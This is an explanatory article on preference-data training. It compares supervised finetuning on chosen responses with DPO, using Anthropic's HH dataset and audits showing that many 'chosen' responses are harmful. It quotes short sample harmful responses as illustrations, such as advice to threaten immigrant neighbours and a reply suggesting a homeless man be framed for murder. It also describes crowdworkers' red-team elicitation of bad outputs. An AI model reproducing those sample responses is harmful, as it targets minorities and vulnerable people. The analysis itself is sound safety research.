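# What supervised finetuning on chosen responses loses from pairwise preference data

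## What is a preference dataset, and how does it come to be used for imitation?

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons for training language models. Each entry, a *preference pair*, holds a prompt (the text that a user sends), two responses, and a label showing which one a judge preferred. The judge can be a paid worker or another language model. Developers collect such data because people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Many developers also reuse the data in a simpler way, by discarding the rejected response in each pair and training a model to imitate the preferred one.

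Suppose a user writes, "My immigrant neighbours are all thieves. How do I scare them into moving out?" One response is, "Living next to thieves is hard, but I can't help you frighten them into leaving." Another is, "Leave a threatening note on their door every night until they go." A judge asked which response is less harmful will correctly pick the first, so it becomes the *chosen response* and the second becomes the *rejected response*. The chosen response is also a *refusal demonstration*, a training example in which the assistant declines a harmful request.

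The chosen response declines the request but still accepts the premise that the neighbours are thieves. This is *harmful framing*, wording that restates, presupposes or partly endorses a harmful idea in a response that may decline the request as a whole. The preference label doesn't record this framing. It shows only that the response was judged better than advice to send threats.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, gives an example of a preference dataset entry with three fields: the prompt "The sky is", a chosen response "blue" and a rejected response "green". To use such a dataset for imitation, a developer ignores the rejected responses.

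### Imitating a response

A language model is a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. A model that "refuses" a request puts most of its probability on responses that decline, but some always remains on other responses, such as the note through the neighbours' door.

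*Supervised finetuning* (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given example responses, token by token. Its loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a response, the whole response has probability 0.01 and a loss of about 4.6. If training raises the last token's probability to 0.4, the loss falls to about 3.2. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use the same loss in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on general text. Finetuning differs mainly in its data and in its use of a *mask* over the prompt, which limits the loss to the response tokens so that the model learns to answer users rather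 than to predict what they will type.

*Chosen-only SFT* applies this loss to the chosen responses of a preference dataset. The formula doesn't include the rejected response, and it doesn't distinguish the words that led to a response being chosen from the other words in it. In the invented pair, "thieves" and "can't" each contribute a term to the sum.

### Learning from the comparison

A *contrastive objective* is a loss that uses both responses and rewards the model for favouring the chosen one over the rejected one. Most such losses start from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that judges prefer the higher-scoring response more often the larger its lead:

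$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ for the prompt $x$. The function $r$ scores a response, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 for the chosen response gives about 0.88.

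The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Two good responses with scores of 7 and 5 produce the same probability as two terrible ones with scores of −5 and −7, so a developer cannot tell from the comparison alone whether the chosen response is good enough to imitate.

The older way to train on such data is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model, which supplies the scores $r$, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The best possible solution to the RLHF problem has a known form, and one can turn that form around to express the score through the language model itself:

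$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big(\Delta(y) + \log Z(x)\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The term $\Delta(y)$, the *log-ratio* of a response, is the change in its log-probability since that copy, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it, and $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum over all possible responses. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses of a pair, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is the loss of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which training averages over all pairs:

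$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)$$

The loss is based on how much more probable each response has become than it was under the reference model, and it falls as the chosen response's increase exceeds the rejected one's by a wider margin. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both increases are zero and the loss is the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, for every pair.

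A DPO training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The more wrongly the model ranks a pair, the more weight the step gives it, so pairs the model already ranks well have little effect. An SFT step, which imitates the chosen response, keeps only the upward push and weights every pair equally, regardless of how the model ranks the two responses.

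DPO and its variants are still standard. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family, used between 150,000 and 260,000 preference pairs to train each model, with a version of the DPO loss that divides each log-ratio by the length of its response.

### How Anthropic collected the HH dataset

Much of the research on safety and preference data relies on one dataset, the *HH dataset* (for "Helpful and Harmless"), which the AI company Anthropic built in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there.

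For the helpful part of the dataset, workers asked for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless part, their instructions were headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". They tried to provoke the model into helping with a harmful goal or using toxic language, then picked the *more harmful* reply. The reply they didn't pick became the chosen response. The harmless part has roughly 44,000 comparisons, and the helpful part has about 118,000.

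Anthropic did not define harm and let the workers follow their own intuitions, hoping that variety would make up for the lack of a definition. The workers' intuitions ranged widely. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the dataset and found prompts about violent crime alongside one that asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' labels on only about 63 percent of a sample of some 320 comparisons from both parts of the dataset.

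This design has two consequences for anyone who wants to imitate the chosen responses. The first is that a chosen response may be only the less bad of two bad responses. Chehbouni and colleagues annotated a set of chosen responses and classed more than two in five as harmful.

The second consequence is that conversations in the harmless part drift towards worse behaviour as they go on, because each one continued from the reply that the worker had picked. By the third or fourth turn, a transcript contains several earlier replies that a worker selected for being more harmful. Whether SFT trains on these replies depends on how the conversation is masked. Lambert describes two common options: train on the assistant's final reply only, or train on every assistant reply. With the second, a developer who thinks they are imitating only the better responses would also raise the probability of the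 worse ones earlier in the conversation.

Bai and colleagues called their own design "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior" and advised others to let workers steer towards the better reply. They were concerned that in reinforcement learning, a model could learn from these data what to avoid, but past the first turn it had no examples of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request, one that explains what is wrong with the request and perhaps talks the user out of it. The model could get a good score by just replying "I can't answer that".

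They used the comparisons to train a reward model and did not imitate the chosen responses at all. Anthropic's card for the public dataset warns that the data are not meant for supervised training of dialogue agents. That warning seems well founded to the extent that the harmless part teaches what to avoid, since the rejected responses are the clearest examples of that.

Most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training are now synthetic, according to Lambert, with a strong language model rating responses that other models wrote. For Olmo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen responses and a sibling with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. Safety pairs can also be synthetic. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes having the model write refusals itself, under a special instruction, an approach chosen over pairing human-written refusals with the model's ordinary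 replies. This recipe is designed to make every chosen response a refusal, which removes one defect of the HH data. The refusals may still contain harmful framing, because an instruction to refuse does not by itself stop the model from repeating the premise.

### Two routes to chosen-only SFT

One reason people finetune a model to imitate the chosen responses is to prepare it for DPO. DPO needs a reference model, which should resemble the model that wrote the responses. Otherwise, the reference would hardly ever produce the responses in the dataset, and the log-ratios in the loss would compare the model being trained with a poor baseline. No suitable model was publicly available for the HH dataset, so Rafailov and colleagues finetuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model with no assistant training, on the chosen responses. They used the result both as the reference and as the starting point for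 DPO.

Chehbouni and colleagues followed the same recipe, giving three older models one pass of SFT on the chosen responses and then two passes of DPO. The recipe is still in use. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) describes a system for answering customer reviews that first imitates replies written by people and then uses those same replies as the chosen responses in DPO. This recipe leaves out the rejected responses only in the first stage, since DPO uses them in the second.

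The other route stops after the first stage, so imitation is the only preference training. Rafailov and colleagues included this as a baseline called *Preferred-FT*. It is appealing because it is simple. SFT needs one log-probability for each pair and works with any ordinary finetuning script, while DPO needs four (two responses, each under the model and its reference).

Developers also used the HH dataset in ordinary finetuning mixtures. Databricks lists it alongside collections of plain instructions and answers as a source for the Instruct and Chat versions of MPT-7B, an open model from 2023. By 2024, Chehbouni and colleagues had counted more than 200 models trained on HH data, though that figure includes all training methods.

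A middle way is to keep the comparison and add a small amount of imitation. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tests the DPO loss plus the SFT loss on the chosen response, with the SFT loss multiplied by a coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.5, the two terms were about equally large at the start of training. The best result on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, came at 0.03, where the SFT term started at about six percent of the size of the DPO term. In that setting, imitation helped most as a light regulariser, a term that limits unwanted changes to the model.

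Early results made chosen-only SFT look weak. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. Preferred-FT brought no significant improvement over the finetuned model it started from, while DPO's summaries beat human-written reference summaries in about 61 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. On HH dialogues, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the dataset's own chosen responses. But GPT-4 was instructed to pick the more *helpful* response, so the evaluation cannot show which method gives a safer model, even though the dataset contains thousands of harmful requests.

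*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports a newer, contrary result on code completion, where a model has to fill a gap in a program without inventing functions that do not exist. SFT on the chosen responses alone came within one percentage point of ORPO, a contrastive objective that combines an SFT-like loss with a penalty on the rejected response. DPO collapsed on the same pairs. Part of the paper's explanation is that the developers selected difficult examples, with plausible wrong answers as the rejected responses, so the chosen responses already contained most of what a model could learn from the comparison.

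It is doubtful how far that carries over to neighbouring cases such as refusals. A gap in a program often has one correct completion, and a model that learns to produce it has learned most of what matters. But a harmful request has many acceptable refusals, and many unacceptable ones that decline while agreeing with the user about the thieves. It is unclear whether discarding the rejected response matters and, if it does, whether it affects how often a model declines or what it writes when it declines.

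## What information is lost when the rejected responses are dropped?

The chosen responses in a preference dataset depend on both what the model that wrote them tends to write and what the judges like. A developer can separate these two influences only if they also have the rejected responses.

### What imitation converges to

Fix a single prompt, and let $\mu(y)$ be the probability that the *source model*, the model that wrote the dataset's responses, answers it with the response $y$. The source model answers twice, independently, and a judge picks one of the two answers. Let $w(y)$ be the average chance that $y$ beats another draw:

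$$w(y) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

A response can become the chosen one in two ways: it comes first and beats the second draw, or it comes second and beats the first. Each has probability $\mu(y)\,w(y)$, so the chosen responses follow the distribution

$$q(y) = 2\,\mu(y)\,w(y)$$

If both draws are the same response, the judge picks one at random. SFT on the chosen responses minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y)$ over draws from $q$. This average is lowest when the model's distribution equals $q$, so chosen-only SFT converges to $q$ given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

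*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) studies the general case, in which a model answers $n$ times and the developer keeps only the best answer. A preference pair is the case $n = 2$, where the paper's formula reduces to the one above if the judge never makes mistakes.

Since $w(y)$ can't exceed 1, $q$ can at most double a response's probability. If the source model gives a superb answer 1 percent of the time, that answer will make up just under 2 percent of the chosen responses, however strongly the judges prefer it. There is no similar limit on how much $q$ can reduce a probability, so an answer that loses to nearly every other answer almost disappears from the chosen responses.

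*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the overall change is modest. A model that perfectly imitates best-of-$n$ answers beats the source model in at most $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons, which is two thirds for pairs. For pairs, the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is at most $\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.19. That is roughly the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 80 percent of the time.

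### Common or preferred?

The same reasoning gives the distribution of the rejected responses, which is $\ell(y) = 2\,\mu(y)\,(1 - w(y))$. Adding the two distributions and dividing one by their sum gives

$$q(y) + \ell(y) = 2\,\mu(y), \qquad \frac{q(y)}{q(y) + \ell(y)} = w(y)$$

The full dataset shows how often the source model wrote a response and how often judges preferred it to the alternative, but the chosen responses alone show only the product of these two rates. A response can be common among them because judges preferred it or because the source model wrote it often.

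Take the prompt about the immigrant neighbours again, and suppose that every response declines. Some of the refusals repeat the premise that the neighbours are thieves, and they make up 60 percent of the chosen responses. At least three different situations would produce that number:

| What the judges do | Source model's refusals that repeat the premise | Chosen responses that repeat it | Rejected responses that repeat it |
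|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefer a refusal without the premise | 77% | 60% | 95% |
| Ignore the premise | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always prefer a refusal with the premise | 37% | 60% | 14% |

In the first row, the judges choose a response without the framing whenever they have the option, yet most of the chosen responses still contain it. Chosen-only SFT would train the same model in all three cases, and that model would repeat the framing in 60 percent of its answers. With the rejected responses, a reader could easily tell which case it was.

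Rafailov and colleagues describe a similar problem with pretraining. A developer may want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Selecting the better of two responses reduces this problem without removing it.

A developer who still has the source model can recover some of the information, because dividing $q$ by $\mu$ gives $2w$. If the source model is also the one being trained, SFT recovers this information implicitly. It moves the model from $\mu$ to $q$, so responses that win more than half of their comparisons become more likely and the others become less likely. But a different model trained on the HH dataset doesn't start at $\mu$. It just moves towards the response distribution of Anthropic's 2022 models, somewhat improved by selection.

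### When both draws are harmful

Suppose that a fraction $h$ of the source model's responses are harmful, and that judges always pick a harmless response when there is one. The chosen response is then harmful only if both responses in the pair are, which happens with probability $h^2$. If 66 percent of the model's responses are harmful, about 44 percent of the chosen responses are too. This is roughly the rate that Chehbouni and colleagues' audit of the HH dataset found, and it can arise without careless judging.

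Choosing the better response from each pair reduces harm proportionally more when the source model is rarely harmful. If the model is harmful 10 percent of the time, the chosen responses are harmful 1 percent of the time, but if it is harmful 90 percent of the time, the share only falls to 81 percent. Sampling more responses helps a lot. With eight to choose from, a model that is harmful 66 percent of the time would yield chosen responses that are harmful less than 4 percent of the time.

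Real judges also make mistakes. If they pick the harmless response in a mixed pair with probability $a$, the harmful share of the chosen responses is

$$h^2 + 2h(1-h)(1-a)$$

As a rough illustration, if $a$ is 0.63, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH workers, the harmful share rises from 44 to about 60 percent, which is not much better than the source model's 66 percent.

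The derivation assumes that both responses are independent draws from one distribution. Some datasets are built differently. The chosen responses in Olmo 3's pairs, for instance, are sampled from one large model, so the factor of two doesn't apply to them. The derivation also assumes that training runs until the model matches $q$. One pass over a few tens of thousands of examples usually stops well short of that, which leaves a blend of $q$ and the model's previous behavior.

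### What DPO aims at instead

If the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the distribution that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The source model's distribution $\mu$ doesn't appear in this formula. How often two responses are compared in the dataset affects how precisely a developer can estimate the difference between their scores, but not the difference itself.

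*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives a version that doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption but does assume that the chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other. DPO then multiplies the reference probability by $(q/\ell)^{1/\beta}$, where $q$ and $\ell$ are a response's frequencies among the chosen and rejected responses. For independent draws from one source model, $q/\ell$ equals $w/(1-w)$ because the factor $2\mu$ cancels. The ratio therefore separates how preferred a response is from how common it is, which the chosen responses alone can't do.

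The DPO optimum also has no fixed limit on how many times it can multiply a response's probability. Pan and colleagues note that developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a response with a reference probability of 0.1 percent scores 1 higher than every alternative. Judges would prefer it to any alternative about 73 percent of the time. The DPO optimum would raise its probability to about 96 percent. If the reference model wrote the pairs, chosen-only SFT would raise it to about 0.15 percent.

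The difference is just as large for harmful responses. If the source model that is harmful 66 percent of the time is also the reference model, and judges pick the harmless response in nine out of ten mixed pairs, chosen-only SFT converges to a model that is harmful 48 percent of the time. The DPO optimum is harmful 18 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$, and less than one time in a billion with $\beta = 0.1$.

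A real model probably won't reach that last number, which is the optimum given unlimited data and a judge whose errors are random. How much a strong push towards the judges' preferences helps also depends on how good those preferences are. On a finite dataset, the DPO loss may not have a minimum. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss for a pair keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, regardless of how probable the chosen response is.

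Discarding the rejected responses also makes learning slower, which is a separate problem from where training would eventually end up. In a 2024 test with Pythia-2.8B, Gui and colleagues drew eight responses per prompt, for HH dialogues and for summaries, and used a reward model as the judge. Perfect imitation of the winners would have beaten the starting model 89 percent of the time, but SFT on the winners brought only a marginal improvement. A loss that combined SFT with a contrast between the best and worst of the eight did far better on the same samples, with a win rate of around 85 percent in the dialogue examples they show.

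SFT on chosen responses can still improve a model a great deal when a better model wrote them, because the limit on best-of-$n$ selection is relative to the model that wrote the responses. Pan and colleagues took Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and continued SFT on the best of five responses per prompt, gathered from several models. With one set of prompts, its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 12.7 to 35.8.

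### One training step on four responses

The endpoints don't show how the model changes during training, and most finetuning runs are short. Suppose a model can answer a harmful request in only four ways: a clean refusal, a refusal with harmful framing, compliance, or an off-topic reply. The dataset contains one pair, in which the refusal with harmful framing was chosen over compliance.

The model assigns each response an unnormalised score, its *logit*, and the response's probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit. An SFT step of size 1 raises the chosen response's logit by one minus its probability and lowers every other response's logit by that response's own probability. A DPO step of the same size with $\beta = 1$, starting at the reference model, raises the chosen logit by one half, lowers the rejected logit by one half, and leaves the others unchanged.

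| Response | Probability at start | Logit change, SFT | Probability after SFT | Logit change, DPO | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Refusal with harmful framing (chosen) | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.43 | +0.50 | 0.34 |
| Compliance (rejected) | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.26 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Off-topic | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 |

Either the SFT step or the DPO step raises the model's refusal rate from 50 percent to about 65 percent, so the refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish the two methods. But the share of refusals that contain the harmful framing rises from 40 percent to 67 percent after the SFT step, and only to 52 percent after the DPO step.

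The clean refusal accounts for much of this gap. It is the best of the four responses, but the SFT step makes it less likely because it isn't the response in the dataset. The DPO step leaves its logit unchanged, and its probability rises slightly because the pair's combined probability falls and the other responses gain the difference.

The pattern of changes matters here more than their sizes, because the SFT and DPO step sizes aren't comparable. The DPO gradient is multiplied by $\beta$, as well as by a weight that is larger for misranked pairs. Cho and colleagues calculate that at a common setting, $\beta = 0.1$, an SFT term of full weight pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does. One way to compare the two fairly is to enlarge the DPO step in the example until the chosen response reaches 0.43, as it does under SFT. The clean refusal is then at 0.29,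 compared with 0.22 under SFT, and compliance is at 0.18, compared with 0.26.

SFT lowers compliance too, even though the rejected response doesn't appear in its loss. Probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of the chosen response lowers the total probability of all other responses. In effect, SFT contrasts the chosen response with the responses the model currently produces. If the rejected response were a random draw from the model, the average first DPO step in the example would be −0.15, +0.40, −0.20 and −0.05, exactly half the SFT step.

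Pan and colleagues prove a general form of this. When the chosen responses come from a fixed source, the rejected ones come from the model in training and $\beta$ is small, DPO is close to SFT on the chosen responses plus a pull towards the reference model. In their experiments, the two methods reached similar benchmark scores. So how much a developer loses by discarding a rejected response depends on where it came from. A response that only shows what the model would already write adds little on average, but one that isolates a particular kind of failure, such as the compliance in the example, shows which part of the model's output training should reduce.

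The example gives every response its own logit. In a real model, responses share parameters, so a training step on one response also changes the probabilities of similar responses, and the clean refusal might well become more likely along with the framed one.

### Where the framing sits in the pair

The four-response example has the harmful framing only in the chosen response. It could also be in both responses, or only in the rejected one, and the losses treat these cases differently:

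| The framing appears | Chosen-only SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the chosen response | Raises it | Raises it |
| In both responses | Raises it | Roughly cancels |
| Only in the rejected response | No direct term | Lowers it |

The entries follow from how DPO treats the rejected response. It pushes that response down as strongly as it pushes the chosen one up, while SFT has no downward push. DPO therefore discourages only traits that distinguish the rejected response from the chosen one. If the chosen response agrees that the neighbours are thieves and the rejected response does not, DPO reinforces the accusation as though it were one of the reasons for the choice.

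The cancellation in the middle row is exact for the opening tokens that both responses share. Suppose both begin "Living next to thieves is hard", after which one continues "but I can't help you frighten them" and the other "so leave a note every night". Each token in the shared opening follows the same text in both responses, so the upward and downward pushes on it are equal. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cancellation becomes unreliable after the responses diverge. The same word may appear later in both, but it follows different text in each, so the two pushes on it may not be equal.

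If the rejected response were "Leave a note every night, since thieves deserve it", both responses would still contain the accusation, but the opposing pushes on it would only partly cancel. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes this in terms of the two responses' gradients, which overlap more as the responses share more similar tokens. The pushes nearly cancel when the responses differ in a few words, but may not when they express the same prejudice in different words.

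A contrast between whole responses therefore doesn't show which words earned the judge's preference. Fodeh and colleagues worked on extracting structured records from text, where most of an answer is brackets and field names. Only about 20 percent of the tokens in one of their datasets, and 13 percent in the other, affected whether the answer was right. Much of DPO's training signal can still go to the remaining tokens after the first difference. The same happens with the wording of a refusal. Once the two responses diverge, DPO pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen one, including any harmful framing.

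The cancellation also removes good content. If both responses open with the same sensible sentence and the model is unsure about it, DPO does nothing directly to make that sentence more likely, as Fodeh and colleagues observe. SFT does make it more likely, so SFT has an advantage when the content the two responses share is worth learning. This may be one reason why so many developers run SFT first.

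Over a whole dataset, the effects in the table average out. Suppose that 30 percent of the chosen responses repeat a harmful premise, and so do 30 percent of the rejected ones. SFT pulls the model's own rate towards 30 percent, which raises it for a model that started at 5 percent and lowers it for one that started at 50. Under DPO, the pushes in the two directions roughly balance, and the rate stays near where it began. This is better for the first model, but the second stays near 50 percent because it needed pairs in which a response was rejected for repeating the premise.

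### Earlier turns in a conversation

The HH dataset contains a large-scale case of exact cancellation. It stores each preference pair as two transcripts of a whole conversation, identical up to the assistant's last reply. Write $s$ for the shared part. The log-probability of a transcript is that of $s$ plus that of the last reply given $s$, and DPO subtracts one transcript from the other:

$$\big[\log \pi_\theta(s) + \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid s)\big] - \big[\log \pi_\theta(s) + \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid s)\big] = \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid s)$$

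The terms for the earlier turns, $s$, cancel for both the trained model and the reference model, so running DPO on the full transcripts gives the same loss with or without a mask over those turns.

SFT has no rejected response to subtract, so the mask alone determines which parts of a conversation the model learns to imitate. If it covers only the user's turns, the model also imitates the earlier assistant replies, which in the harmless part of the dataset are the worse ones. With no mask, the model also learns to write the workers' provocations. Masking everything before the final reply avoids both problems, but *unrolling* brings the earlier assistant replies back. Lambert describes unrolling as splitting a long conversation into several training examples, one for each assistant reply. Each example masks everything before its own reply, but the earlier replies are the targets of other examples.

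The formulas for $q$ and $\ell$ can be used to estimate the damage. A worker in the harmless part continues from the worse of two replies, so earlier replies follow the distribution of rejected responses. Suppose the source model's replies are harmful 66 percent of the time and the judges make no mistakes. Then 88 percent of the earlier replies are harmful, compared with 44 percent of the final chosen ones. In a conversation with one earlier reply, the average across both replies is 66 percent, the same as without selection. With three earlier replies the average is 77 percent, so a developer who used the wrong mask would train on "chosen" conversations that are more harmful than the source model's ordinary output.

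The same mask does not cause this damage in the helpful part of the dataset, where conversations improve as they go on, as Bai and colleagues note.

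## How often is the chosen response itself harmful?

In the harmless part of the HH dataset, nearly half of the chosen responses are harmful. In November 2024, Chehbouni and colleagues published labels for a random sample of about 4,200 of its 42,000 chosen conversations. They classed 43.7 percent as harmful and only 11.8 percent as the kind of conversation Anthropic had wanted to collect. The rest were harmless only because the model had failed to give a usable answer.

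### The audit of the HH dataset

The auditors read 400 conversations to see what kinds of response came up, settled on three categories, and then applied them to the larger sample.

| Category | Share | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | The assistant declines for safety reasons, or explains what is harmful about the subject and gives advice | A user calls old people a burden on society. The assistant replies that this sounds unfair and offers to talk about it |
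| Unhelpful | 44.5% | The assistant writes nonsense, misunderstands, repeats the question or asks for more information | A user asks for a list of perverse words. The assistant prints a placeholder where a word should be |
| Harmful | 43.7% | The assistant answers the harmful request or voices harmful opinions about a minority group | A user wants to pay a worker off the books. The assistant offers to help |

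The failures are nearly as bad to imitate as the harmful answers. If a developer removed every harmful conversation, 79 percent of the remainder would be failures, and SFT would teach the model to be confused by harmful requests. The models the auditors trained on the dataset picked up this habit. Only about 5,000 of the 42,000 conversations are worth imitating.

The sample is large enough that chance could shift these shares by only a percentage point or two, but the labels are less certain. The paper's authors did the audit themselves and labelled each conversation once. As a check, they compared two sets of labels for 400 conversations. The totals were close, with 162 harmful conversations in one set and 170 in the other, but the labels often differed on individual conversations. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50. Given how common each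 category is, that corresponds to matching labels for about 70 percent of the conversations. In one disputed case, the assistant said it would rather the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational, which one annotator called harmful and another called acceptable.

Two features of the method may have raised the harmful share. Some workers sent harmless prompts, such as the one about alphabet soup, and a plain answer to such a prompt doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. The harmful category includes explicit answers to the worker's prompt, so read literally, it would include some harmless answers. The auditors also labelled whole conversations, in which the earlier replies tend to be worse. A conversation might count as harmful even though its final reply, the one that won the comparison, is fine.

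The audit doesn't count harmful framing separately. To be acceptable, a response mainly had to refuse to engage with the request. A refusal that agrees the immigrant neighbours are thieves might pass that test, or it might count as harmful because of its opinion of a minority group.

To cover the remaining nine tenths of the conversations, the auditors trained a small classifier, based on the language model BERT, on their labels. It correctly classified 81 percent of harmful conversations and 79 percent of unhelpful ones, but only 52 percent of acceptable ones. The predicted shares for the whole harmless part barely differed from those in the sample, which suggests that the sample was representative. The similarity doesn't show that the labels were right, because the classifier was trained on them.

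### Other measurements of chosen responses

*Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) used automatic tools instead of human annotators to measure chosen responses in the HH dataset and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a later safety dataset from Peking University.

| Measurement | HH | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 prefers the chosen response to the rejected one | 34.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-3.5 prefers the chosen response to the rejected one | 54.0% | 56.0% |
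| Beaver classifier flags the chosen response as toxic | 33.9% | 8.0% |
| Perspective API flags the chosen response as toxic | 4.0% | 1.6% |

The two toxicity detectors give such different results because Perspective mostly catches explicit abuse, while the Beaver classifier also covers unethical advice and other harm in polite language. A developer who screened the HH dataset with Perspective alone would conclude that it contained almost no harmful content.

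GPT-4's preferences are harder to interpret, because a rate below one half could mean that GPT-4 leaned towards the rejected responses or only that some comparisons were ties. Duan and colleagues also scored the responses with a separate reward model and found only a small gap in harmlessness between the chosen and rejected ones. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the chosen responses scored 0.27 points higher on average, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5.

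The Beaver figure of 8 percent for PKU-SafeRLHF is hard to believe. People labelled both responses unsafe in 47 percent of that dataset's pairs, so at least 47 percent of its chosen responses are unsafe by human judgement. The classifier flagged 41 percent of all responses in the dataset, so if it flagged only 8 percent of the chosen ones, it would have to flag about 73 percent of the rejected ones. Yet it flagged only 47 percent of the responses that people labelled unsafe. The human labels are the better guide here. If the classifier misses as large a share of unsafe responses in the HH dataset, its figure of 34 percent there is an undercount, which would fit with the audit's 44 percent.

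*Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a much lower estimate. GPT-4 Turbo reviewed about 2,000 HH examples and flagged 194, or 9.7 percent, as harmful. This may not contradict the audit, because the harmless part makes up only about 27 percent of HH. If the sample came from both parts and the helpful part contained almost no harmful responses, we would expect about 12 percent at the audit's rate.

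GPT-4 Turbo also judged the preference label wrong in under 1 percent of the examples, which seems to conflict with GPT-4's frequent disagreement in Duan and colleagues' test. But GPT-4 Turbo was told which response people had chosen and asked whether that choice was reasonable, and most choices between two responses can be defended after the fact.

### Why relative labels allow this

In one pair that Chehbouni and colleagues reproduce, a user claims to be a detective with an unsolved murder and suggests pinning it on a homeless man in jail. The chosen response expresses some doubt, then asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to pick from instead. The rejected response proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The rejected response is arguably worse, and the dataset has no label for "both are bad", so it stores the chosen response as harmless. Chehbouni and colleagues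 call this an "illusion of choice".

Judges, even competent ones, may also choose on grounds other than safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians compare 13 language models' answers to medical questions and rate each answer on separate scales. In 46 percent of about 5,200 comparisons, the clinician rated the chosen answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. The study used these comparisons to evaluate models, not to train them.

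Most of those comparisons were ties on safety, many presumably between two safe answers. The clinicians chose the less safe answer in only 4 percent of comparisons, but their preference often carried no information about safety. Length, clarity and completeness predicted their choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

### Can two bad responses still be informative?

A defender of the HH design could reply that a preference label was only meant to show which response is better, which is useful even when both are bad. In the detective's case, the chosen response is better because it hesitates. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs could learn that hesitation is good and further accusations are bad, and then give a high score to a firm refusal even though none of the pairs contains one.

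This is a good defence of training on comparisons but not of chosen-only SFT, which would teach the model to ask about homeless friends.

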